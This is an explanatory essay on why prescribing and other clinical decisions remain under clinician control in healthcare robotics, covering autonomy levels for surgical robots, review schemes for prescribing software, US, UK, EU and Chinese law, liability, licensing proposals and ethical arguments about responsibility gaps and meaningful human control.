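# Why prescribing and other clinical decisions stay under human control in healthcare robotics, and where robot autonomy is accepted

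## What healthcare robots decide and what they carry out

Healthcare robotics is the branch of robotics that deals with patient care. It includes arms that hold surgical instruments, exoskeletons that help people walk again after a stroke, and carts that bring supplies to a ward. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Transformed Health Ecosystems* (Denecke and Baudoin, 2022) discusses physical systems like these alongside virtual systems, which consist only of software, and hybrids of the two. Some of these machines already cut bone or adjust a dose of insulin with little human input, but a clinician (a doctor or other professional licensed to treat patients) normally remains responsible for the diagnosis and the prescription. Explaining this division requires separating two meanings of "autonomous": deciding on a treatment and carrying it out.

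### One patient's path

A seventy-year-old man comes to a hospital with a fever and a cough. A nurse draws blood and a radiographer X-rays his chest. Both tasks are physical, although a doctor had to judge which tests were worth doing. The doctor then diagnoses bacterial pneumonia from the results and chooses a drug, both of which are purely matters of judgement. The man once got a rash after taking penicillin, and he would much rather go home than stay on a ward. An X-ray shows neither fact, but both affect what the doctor should prescribe. The dose depends partly on how well his kidneys work. Calculating it involves some arithmetic, but someone has to decide which numbers to use.

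*Appropriate Prescribing of Medications* (Pollock, Bazaldua and Dobbie, 2007) describes a six-step approach to prescribing that the World Health Organization advocates. The prescriber defines the patient's problem, sets an objective for the treatment, selects a drug, starts it (having also considered treatments other than drugs), gives the patient instructions and warnings, and later checks whether the treatment is working. Very little of this is physical, and sending the prescription to the pharmacy partway through takes a few seconds.

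Pharmacy work involves both judgement and physical tasks. The pharmacist has to check for allergies and interactions with other drugs, then release the right quantity in the right form, according to an older *Patient Safety Primer* from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). A machine that counts tablets takes over the release but not the checks. In hospitals, nurses or other trained staff generally give the drug to the patient, while elsewhere patients or their caregivers do so, according to AHRQ's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*. Hanging a drip is physical work, but a nurse who stops it after seeing a new rash has made a clinical judgement. In monitoring, a sensor can take the man's temperature every minute, but on the third day someone still has to decide whether a lingering fever means that the antibiotic has failed.

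Clinical judgement means deciding what is wrong with a patient, whether to treat and how, given that patient's condition and wishes. A machine has *autonomy in clinical judgement* when it makes the diagnosis or chooses the treatment itself. It has *autonomy in physical tasks* when it carries out movements or deliveries by itself to reach a goal that a person has set. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a "professional brain", which reasons about care, from a "physical brain", which senses, plans movements and acts. It adds that many failures may arise where the two connect. Even an accurate diagnostic model can lead to harm if a robot acts on a diagnosis before anyone learns how uncertain it is.

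A machine can have a great deal of autonomy in choosing a treatment and none in physically carrying it out, or the reverse. In October 2026 the New York company Nolla Health began to offer acne prescriptions in Utah through an app, with no robot involved. Patients scan their faces and enter their medical history, as HealthDay reports in *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The software scores the acne from clear to severe, uses the score and the history to pick a treatment from eight medicines for the skin, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. TSolution One, a robot for knee and hip replacement, mills the patient's bone by itself while the surgeon watches the cutting tool, as Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) describe in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*. The bone it removes will not grow back, but the robot plays no part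 in deciding whether the patient needs the replacement.

In any robot, as Denecke and Baudoin explain, sensors collect data, a processor interprets them and actuators, such as motors, produce the response. Software does the interpreting. A prescribing app, such as the acne app, is that software on its own, which is why it is relevant to robotics. Somebody has to answer for its decisions whether or not it also controls a robotic arm.

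### The scale from 0 to 5

Engineers usually grade medical robots by *level of autonomy*, on a scale from full human control to full machine control. Much later work uses the version that Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed in *Medical robotics* (2017). Medical robots had no such scale then, although self-driving cars did.

At level 0 the robot has no autonomy. Yang and colleagues put *teleoperation* here, in which a person controls the robot's every movement from a console. The robot may scale down the surgeon's hand movements, but it still makes the motion the surgeon intended. At level 1 the human keeps continuous control and the robot adds mechanical guidance. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (2026) describes some dental implant robots that work this way. The clinician holds the drill while the arm steadies it and restricts where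 it can go. At level 2 the human gives separate commands instead of controlling the robot continuously. For example, the surgeon indicates where a row of stitches should run, and the robot sews it while the surgeon watches and steps in when necessary.

At level 3 the system works out strategies for a task, and a human selects or approves one. Yang and colleagues also place here a powered artificial leg that senses when its wearer wants to move and adjusts without the wearer's attention. That example fits the definition poorly, because no one selects or approves a strategy while the wearer is walking. At level 4 the robot makes medical decisions under the supervision of a qualified doctor, much as a trainee surgeon operates under a senior one. At level 5 the robot needs no human. It would be a robot surgeon that performs an entire operation, which Yang and colleagues still called science fiction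 in 2017. They also saw a legal difficulty, because a robot at level 5, and possibly at level 4, would be practising medicine, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices but not medical practice.

Lee and colleagues tightened these definitions to grade FDA-cleared surgical robots. They drew partly on an international technical report, IEC/TR 60601-4-1. As Nagy and Haidegger (2022) explain in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, that report splits autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. Level 0 on the adapted scale covers operations without a robot, so robots run from level 1 to level 5, and teleoperation moves up to level 1.

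| Level (Lee and colleagues) | Who generates the plan | Who selects it | Who executes it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgery with ordinary hand instruments |
| 1 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with the robot's help | da Vinci, a teleoperated robot for keyhole surgery |
| 2 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
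| 3 | Robot | Surgeon, who may revise it | Robot | TSolution One, which mills bone for a new joint |
| 4 | Robot | Robot, but the surgeon must approve | Robot | None cleared |
| 5 | Robot | Robot | Robot | None cleared |

At level 2 and above, the robot also monitors its own actions, and the surgeon may supervise at any level. Most robots on the US market are at level 1.

The scale measures two kinds of autonomy. Between levels 1 and 2, the robot takes over the movement, which is autonomy in physical tasks. Between levels 2 and 4, it takes over generating plans and then choosing one, which is closer to clinical judgement. Even so, a level 3 robot's plan covers only matters such as where to cut, after someone has decided that the patient should have the operation. The acne app doesn't fit the scale well because it generates, selects and sends off a treatment, like a machine near the top of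 the scale, but has no physical contact with patients.

### What a single number hides

Specialists disagree about how autonomous even familiar robots are. In *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues (2021) put da Vinci at autonomy level 0 because it makes no decisions. They note that this helped such robots win regulatory approval and let the manufacturer argue that the surgeon bears all the responsibility unless there is a technical failure. Lee and colleagues put the same robot at level 1. Classifications of bone-milling robots also differ. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) assigns them to level 4, while Lee and colleagues assign one of them, TSolution One, to level 3.

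The higher grade is based on how the tool moves, because the robot removes bone in a programmed sequence once the surgeon has validated the plan. Lee and colleagues instead consider who drew up the plan and who chose it. *Surgery 4.0* also gives level 4 to laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser then reshapes the cornea. On Lee and colleagues' definitions, this sounds more like level 2. Attanasio and colleagues call a system *automatic* if it behaves predictably and makes only small adjustments, and *autonomous* if it can plan afresh when conditions change a great deal. A laser that runs a fixed programme is automatic in this sense, even if the surgeon's hands do very little. It still has autonomy in physical tasks, since a person has set the goal and the machine does the work.

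A robot's level of autonomy also does not measure its risk. Lee and colleagues say that risk depends on the procedure. Yang and colleagues had earlier warned that level 3 autonomy can have very different regulatory implications in a home-assistance robot and a surgical robot.

Wu and colleagues therefore propose to report four dimensions separately:

- what the robot can sense, plan or execute;
- what the AI can recommend, prioritise or explain;
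- how far the workflow can proceed without continuous human input;
- who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions, can override the system and remains accountable.

A single grade could not capture the differences between TSolution One and the acne app. On the first dimension, TSolution One scores high because it cuts bone by itself, while the app performs no physical task. On the second, the robot's software proposes how to prepare the bone for the patient's anatomy, while the app assesses the disease and picks the drug. The robot's workflow runs by itself only during milling, while a surgeon watches, but the app's can run by itself from the face scan to the pharmacy. As for authority, the surgeon sets the robot's goal and approves its plan before any cutting starts. With the app, the physician's role shrinks as the Utah trial proceeds, and each prescription carries a clinician's name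 although no clinician wrote it.

Wu and colleagues nonetheless sort systems into four grades of their own: low, assistant, task-based and high. Their examples of high autonomy are structured patient intake and triage (sorting patients by urgency) and companion robots that monitor people over long periods. They grade most surgical robots as low or assistant, so a patient intake system can rank above a robot that operates inside the abdomen. This is reasonable if the grade measures how long a machine runs without a person, but misleading if a hospital reads it as a ranking of risk. Wu and colleagues advise grading each task or module in its own context. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* (2026) likewise treats autonomy as a property of single tasks and rarely of a whole procedure.

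### When the clinician checks the machine

A clinician can hold authority over a machine and check very little of what it does. Much depends on when the check happens.

Under *prior review*, a clinician must approve each machine decision before it takes effect. The company Doctronic began its Utah trial this way, with software that handles renewals of existing prescriptions. In April 2026 a licensed physician was still approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board. The software must also *escalate* difficult cases, meaning that it stops and passes them to a physician, for instance when the information about a patient conflicts. Prior review suits prescriptions because they can usually wait. But it takes a clinician's time for every decision,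 so it saves less labour than one might expect from automation.

A clinician cannot approve each millimetre of a blade's movement during surgery, so surgical robots work under *supervised execution*, in which the machine acts by itself while a clinician watches and can stop it. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) describes a robotic assistant of this type. The surgeon chooses the task, the robot plans and performs small movements within limits approved beforehand, and the surgeon can override it at any moment. This safeguard depends on the surgeon's attention and on problems becoming visible early enough to stop.

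*Later review* means a clinician checks all or a sample of the machine's decisions after they have taken effect. Utah's Department of Commerce plans to move Doctronic to a check soon after each renewal and then, if the results are good, to random samples. HealthDay reports that a physician reviews the acne app's prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and in weekly checks after the fact for the next 400. From then on, the physician spot-checks at least 10% once a month.

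Suppose such a spot-check picks one prescription in ten at random. A physician then has a 10% chance of reviewing any given faulty prescription. If the software repeats the same fault in 20 prescriptions, the chance of reviewing at least one of them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Sampling is therefore a fair way to discover recurring faults, provided the physician recognises them. It does much less for the individual patient, who may have used the wrong cream for weeks before the fault is found.

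The American Medical Association (AMA) has built comparable distinctions into the codes US clinicians use to report their services. Its *CPT Appendix S*, as revised in May 2026, classifies only software. *Assistive* software presents clinically relevant data, and *augmentative* software derives something new from the data, such as a risk score, but neither draws a conclusion. *Autonomous* software does, and it has three levels. At level I, a clinician must accept or reject each recommendation, which amounts to prior review, so some software the AMA calls autonomous cannot act until the clinician agrees. At level II, the clinician has a reasonable opportunity to cancel an action before it happens, for example through an alert. This falls short of prior review because the action can go ahead if the clinician misses the alert. At level III, the software starts to manage the patient by itself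 and continues unless a clinician intervenes. This is close to later review, since oversight typically covers many of the software's actions together.

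## Laws that reserve prescribing to licensed people

A prescription is both a clinical decision and a legal permission for a pharmacist to supply a drug they could not otherwise lawfully supply. Most countries allow only certain licensed people to give that permission, under laws that mostly predate prescribing software. Lawyers in the United States disagree about whether those laws already bar software from prescribing.

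### The federal wording and the bill to change it

Section 503(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the 1938 statute that governs medicines and medical devices, lets a pharmacist dispense a prescription-only drug only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug" or as a refill authorised by the prescriber. Dispensing the drug in any other way counts as misbranding it, which is a federal offence. The section does not list who counts as a practitioner. It relies on licensing laws, which in practice means state laws, and until recently no state had let anything but a human prescribe.

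Representative David Schweikert of Arizona wants to widen the phrase. His bill, H.R. 238, is U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), and its working part is a single sentence. According to the copy of the text in AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), the quoted phrase would include "artificial intelligence and machine learning technology" that meets two conditions:

- a statute of the state involved authorises the technology to prescribe the drug involved;
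- the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the technology as a device.

The first condition, state authorisation, applies to each drug separately, so a state could let software prescribe acne creams but not blood thinners, as Legisletter's *H.R. 238* points out. The second, FDA authorisation, can be met through any of four routes, including clearance of a device that closely resembles one already on sale, emergency authorisation, and full approval of a high-risk device. Both conditions must be met, so either the state or the FDA could block the software from prescribing.

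The bill also does not specify which drugs or settings are suitable, or whether a physician must review what the software prescribes, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025), which reported doctors' objections. Because the machine would count as the practitioner, a prescription might have no human *prescriber of record*, the licensed person whose name and licence appear on it. The change would apply only "in this subsection", so H.R. 238 would not alter the separate federal statute that covers opioids and other controlled drugs and requires their prescribers to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration.

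Congress has shown little interest in H.R. 238. Rep. David Schweikert introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and it had no cosponsors by June 2026. In late August 2026, the legislation tracker Modern Action still listed the bill's referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce as the latest action. A similar bill from January 2023 never got past committee, according to *Bill would allow AIs to prescribe FDA-approved drugs*, from Schweikert's office. H.R. 238 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

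### Two regulators for one machine

American states license the people who practise medicine, and the FDA regulates the products they use. This division works well enough for a surgeon and a scalpel, since neither a medical licence nor FDA clearance of a device substitutes for the other. Prescribing software is a product that does a licensed person's work, so it falls under both systems. A state may regard it as practising medicine without a licence, and the FDA may regard it as a device sold without authorisation.

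Utah waived some of its own rules for Doctronic's renewal software. In a 2026 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the lawyers Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen and the physician Ravi Parikh questioned whether that was enough. In Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, Gerke raises two legal questions. The first is whether the software is a medical device. If so, it would typically need FDA review before reaching the market, even for a pilot, and it does not appear to have had any. The second is whether the federal Act lets an AI tool prescribe at all. Gerke thinks a lawful refill probably requires a human clinician to be involved. Utah's agreement with the company settles neither question, because a state can waive only state law.

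Doctronic's executives take the opposing view, that their AI is part of the practice of medicine and therefore a matter for the states. Utah takes the same position, according to *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* by Eric Bressman (2026), a physician at the University of Pennsylvania. The executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission, KSL reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* Bressman himself reads the FDA's guidance as making Doctronic's software a device. He also argues that H.R. 238 suggests the law is at best unsettled, since nobody would need the bill if AI could already prescribe. But the bill's stated purpose is "to clarify" that AI can qualify, which weakens his inference, because Congress could merely be confirming what the law already allows.

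The state-practice argument is most plausible on the question of who may prescribe. Section 503(b) relies on state law to define licensed practitioners, so a state that formally licensed a machine could claim that the machine was "licensed by law". Utah has only waived rules for a trial, which falls short of licensing. The argument also does little to settle whether a product is a device, because a product can be a device whatever a state calls its user. The federal Act protects medical practice by barring the FDA from interfering when a practitioner prescribes or administers a "legally marketed device" to a patient. Once physicians stop approving each renewal, Doctronic arguably falls outside that protection because it has neither a practitioner nor a legally marketed device.

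A court would rule on this only if somebody brought a case, and private citizens cannot sue to enforce the federal Act. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants Utah to suspend the programme, quotes the journal article's conclusion that the chatbot "should probably be considered a device" and that nothing will happen unless the FDA acts.

### What "independently review the basis" requires

The FDA does not regulate all clinical software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency reads the exclusion. The agency issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a revised version on 29 January. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

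1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to that professional.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

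According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by stating in plain language who should use the software and for which patients, what information it needs, how they developed it, what data they relied on and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should also show the facts relevant to the recommendation and point out what is missing or odd. For example, software that suggests an antibiotic for the man with pneumonia and a past rash from penicillin should show the doctor that it took the rash into account. If his record has no recent kidney test, the software should point that out too.

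Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a proper review. The FDA bases this partly on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and expects this bias to get worse under time pressure. It has not defined "time-critical", as the law firm Covington & Burling complains in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

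Under the guidance, the FDA is more lenient toward software that advises doctors than software that advises patients. It does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that uses symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics to recommend one specific antibiotic for a professional to consider, if only one option is clinically appropriate. A program that gives the same recommendation directly to a patient meets the definition of a device, though the FDA leaves some low-risk patient software alone under other policies. An emergency physician who had recently joined an AI medicine company objected to this difference in the Los Angeles Times piece *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), noting that the exception covers only AI with a doctor in the loop. The physician has a commercial interest but describes the rule correctly.

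Nolla Health's acne app seems to fail at least two of the criteria. It analyses pictures of the patient's face, which fails the first, and it issues prescriptions, whereas the third allows only support and recommendations. Doctronic is harder to classify. As long as a physician approves every renewal, the company could argue that its software only advises that physician, although the chatbot also deals directly with patients. That argument fails once renewals are automatic, because no professional reviews the basis for a prescription before it goes out.

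The fourth criterion guarantees less human control than it appears to, because it concerns what the maker intends the professional to be able to do. The software does not become a device just because a doctor approves every suggestion after a glance.

### The FDA on prescribing chatbots

In July 2026 an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. However, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, a narrow product that the FDA cleared in December 2025 and that talks to patients through a language model. UpDoc follows a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision and does not decide for itself what to prescribe.

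The FDA set out its most detailed thinking so far in a discussion paper of 18 August 2026 on devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It proposes to rate each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Prescribing is an "action-taking" function, which generally carries more risk than giving information, but the amount of risk varies. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives the FDA's own example, in which autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A maker would not avoid a high rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to an output that in substance directs the patient to act.

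The FDA also suggests testing these devices somewhat as the medical profession tests doctors. A device would first take standardised tests of its knowledge and safety, including whether it recognises an emergency and stays within its scope. The maker would then confirm that it performs well in more realistic conditions, for example by running it silently alongside ordinary care or having clinicians judge how it handles real cases. The agency asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. For prescribing, this would mean discovering some errors only after patients had taken the drugs.

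None of this is policy. On its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Comments closed on 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that formal policy could still be months or years away, and that the FDA avoided the threshold question of which functions count as devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency has authority over a device that performs a doctor's duties.

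### Britain, China and the European Union

British law is clearer. Regulation 214 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 forbids anyone to sell or supply a prescription-only medicine except on a prescription from an "appropriate practitioner", which the regulations define by listing professions. The list includes doctors and dentists, as well as nurses, pharmacists, optometrists, paramedics and some others who have qualified as prescribers, several of them only for certain medicines. Software belongs to none of these professions, so a machine could become a prescriber only if ministers or Parliament changed the law. The best-known exemption from the prescription requirement is the *patient group direction*, a written instruction that lets health professionals supply a medicine to any patient who meets set criteria. Applying one is close to following an algorithm, but a registered professional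 still has to do it.

In 2022, China's National Health Commission issued trial rules for supervising online medical care that require the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription personally and forbid the use of AI to generate prescriptions automatically. A separate article bars AI software from taking the doctor's place in providing care. The rules cover online consultations, and it is less clear how they treat a draft prescription that software prepares and a doctor edits.

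In the European Union, each member state decides who may prescribe. The directive on cross-border healthcare lets patients use a prescription from one member state in another. It defines a prescription as one issued by a regulated health professional who is legally entitled to issue it. Two other EU laws apply to software that contributes to prescribing decisions, and neither is specific to medicines.

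Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk AI, which includes most AI that serves as a medical device, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The article does not require a person to approve each output. Oversight must match the system's risk and autonomy, so a maker could try to satisfy the article with supervised execution. These duties do not yet bind device makers. The Act as passed applied them to medical devices from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028.

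Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A prescription, or a refusal to renew one, very probably has such effects. Fully automated decisions that use health data are still allowed in some cases, mainly when the patient gives explicit consent, but a patient who consents may demand that a human intervene.

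In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 where a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By analogy, having a doctor sign everything may not be enough to avoid Article 22 if the doctor simply follows the machine. The court's test is stricter than the FDA's fourth criterion because it depends on how people actually use the output.

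### Who pays when a prescription does harm

A patient harmed by a prescription can usually sue the clinician for malpractice. The patient must show that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent professional, and caused the harm by doing so. The duty comes from the relationship between provider and patient. A doctor who signs a prescription drafted by software has much the same liability as one who wrote it, and the software's suggestion is a poor defence if a competent colleague would have noticed the problem. The patient cannot sue the software itself, which has no money or licence.

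The other route is a product liability claim against the maker. Here the patient generally has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, and in many cases need not prove carelessness. In the United States, several doctrines complicate such a claim:

- Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.
- Makers of drugs and devices can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, whom the law treats as a *learned intermediary* between maker and patient. If there is no doctor, the reason for the rule disappears.
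- Under *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a Supreme Court decision of 2008, full FDA approval of a device blocks most claims under state law that it was unsafe. Devices that the FDA cleared only for their similarity to older ones generally get no such protection.

Prescribing software that has never been through FDA review is not covered by the protection in *Riegel*. A company that avoids that review may reach patients sooner, but it gives up the strongest legal protection a device maker can have.

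The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for patients to sue makers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. Patients must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A maker remains liable for defects that its own later updates introduce. The directive does not cover a doctor's services, so national law still governs malpractice.

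All these rules are easiest to apply when a licensed person has signed the prescription. *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (Holland & Knight, Legal 500, 2026) finds that US states will let AI support care and sometimes deliver it, but expect licensed humans to remain accountable. If no licensed person is accountable, the law has to give the patient somebody else to sue, and most serious proposals for AI prescribing try to do so.

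### Proposals to license the machine

Bressman proposes licensing such software much as states license doctors, instead of regulating it as a device. The FDA's device framework was developed around hardware and works best for products with one narrow task, such as reading a particular scan. A generative model may interpret laboratory results, set doses and counsel patients, which makes it more like a practitioner. A licence would require proof of competence before use and monitoring afterwards. Passing an exam like those doctors take would not be enough, because a model can do well on test questions and still invent facts or agree too readily with the patient. Bressman wants common national standards run by a central authority, and compares Utah's approach to American medicine before 1910, when the quality of medical schools varied greatly.

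The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, also wants licences but would leave them to the states. Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act memo* (2026) presents its model bill as a way to license AI as "clinical practice" so that companies need not wait for federal device clearance. Under the September 2026 version, the company would become the licensed provider, and its software could diagnose and prescribe without human supervision of each case. The company would start with a two-year provisional licence and get a full one once its performance matched that of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would automatically get the provisional licence on the basis of its own sworn statement, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026).

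That default is hard to reconcile with Bressman's insistence on measuring the risks before patients are exposed to them. The bill does address liability. When a patient relies on the service, it recognises the provider–patient relationship that a malpractice claim requires. But it cannot exempt anyone from federal device law, even if a state declares the software to be a service. H.R. 238 is more cautious on this point because it also requires the FDA's agreement.

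Legislators in Iowa and Idaho introduced versions of the Cicero bill in 2026. Iowa's would have created a board of autonomous medical practice whose members included a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse. It advanced in the House in March despite objections from a physicians' group, whose lobbyist wanted a trained human as a "safety check" (Iowa Public Radio, *House bill would expand AI use in health care*, 2026). Neither bill passed. Cicero's director for health policy attributes such opposition mainly to doctors' economic fears. Texas and Wyoming have followed Utah in waiving particular rules for AI companies, which requires no new kind of licence.

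Other states are moving the opposite way. New York legislators introduced a bill in spring 2026 that likens clinical AI to a person practising medicine without a licence. The physician in the *Los Angeles Times* warned that it could outlaw even basic medical guidance from AI. Nevada has already prohibited AI systems from providing mental health care, according to the AMA. In all, state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in healthcare in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law by the end of July, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026). In Congress, Senator Bill Cassidy released a discussion draft in October that would divide oversight of health AI between the FDA and the federal office for health information technology, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026).

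Utah's AI office published a draft of a permanent law on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 legislative session and has invited changes. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's three classes of clinical AI. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system may act first under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action afterwards. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review", which the draft defines as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. The company behind such a system would be held responsible as a provider and could not be shielded from a malpractice claim.

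## Ethical reasons for keeping a clinician responsible

Laws that reserve prescribing to licensed people may be out of date, so they do not prove that a clinician ought to be responsible. The ethical arguments for keeping a clinician responsible are easier to judge when applied to a particular case.

A woman of 72 takes apixaban, a blood thinner, because her irregular heartbeat could cause a clot and then a stroke. She requests a renewal through an app. Her stools have been black for ten days, which can mean bleeding in the stomach, but she blames the iron tablets she takes for tiredness and reports no side effects on the form. The software renews the drug for 90 days, and no clinician sees the request. A week later she collapses from loss of blood.

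The renewal was reasonable based on what she had typed, but it was wrong for her physical condition. Refusing more renewals would not by itself have made the software safer, since a patient who stops a blood thinner without good reason may have a stroke.

### Who answers for the harm

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people ordinarily assign blame for machines and other objects. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because the user could not have expected that. But when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its behaviour depends partly on experience that neither its maker nor its user could foresee. Matthias argues that nobody can fairly take the blame for harm caused by such a machine's decisions, and calls this a *responsibility gap*.

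One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for cancer cells in biopsy images and is intended for places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers accepted extra false alarms to miss fewer cancers. If the program reports cancer in a healthy person, the designers can say they made a sensible trade-off, and the local staff lack the expertise to spot the error.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) considers who could be blamed when a weapon that picks its own targets commits what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmers may have warned of the weapon's limits, and they cannot predict every choice a truly autonomous system makes. The officer who sent it into battle did not control its choice. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because only something that can suffer can be punished. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because respect for the people killed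 requires that somebody can answer for their deaths.

Applied to the renewal, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a harm only if that person had enough knowledge and control to prevent it.
2. When software renews a drug by itself, nobody has that knowledge and control over the individual renewal.
3. Software cannot bear responsibility.
4. Patients should not face serious harm from decisions for which nobody can answer.
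5. Therefore a person who understands the patient's case should make the decision.

But someone could agree to take responsibility for the software before anything goes wrong. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens reply to Sparrow that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever a robot does. A hospital or a software company could do much the same. Nolan (2026) reports in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* that Doctronic, the company in Utah's renewal trial, has a malpractice insurance policy that covers its AI. Insurance could pay the woman's hospital bills even if no individual was at fault.

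Responsibility involves more than compensation. Sparrow thinks that grieving relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and why the death happened. A company that has accepted liability can tell them only if it keeps records and investigates. Somebody also has to add a question about black stools to the form for the next patient.

The woman's case probably doesn't contain a responsibility gap. Somebody wrote a form for people on blood thinners and left out the signs of bleeding, which looks like ordinary carelessness. A gap is more plausible when an error would have survived careful design and testing. Matthias's version of the argument also depends on machines that learn while in use, whereas many medical products stay the same until the maker updates them. The argument gives good reason to require that someone accept responsibility before the software goes into use, but it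 doesn't have to be a clinician.

### What counts as human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which critics wanted more than a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, define it by two conditions, both of which a system must meet.

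The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. The test, adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick, is what the system would have done if the facts had been different. For example, one image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

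The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it does and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The same person has to meet both parts. If the programmers know the system's limits but assume the users are responsible, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate the system, nobody satisfies the condition.

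The reason for prescribing the woman apixaban is that protection from a stroke outweighs the risk of bleeding. The software renewed the drug when she was bleeding, just as it would have if she had been well. Its output depended on her answer and not on her health, much as the classifier's output depended on the snow. A single miss does not prove that tracking fails, because the tracking condition requires only a sufficient response across cases. What counts as sufficient varies with the setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would expect a healthcare robot to respond more to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

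Whether tracing fails depends on what the people behind the app knew and what responsibility they accepted. A medical director would satisfy the condition if they knew that the form could miss a hidden bleed and accepted responsibility for that. If the engineers left such risks to the clinic and the clinic assumed that the software screened for bleeding, nobody would satisfy it.

The argument for a clinician is that decisions that can kill a patient should stay under meaningful human control, which requires tracking and tracing, and that software acting alone may lack either one. A clinician should therefore control the renewal.

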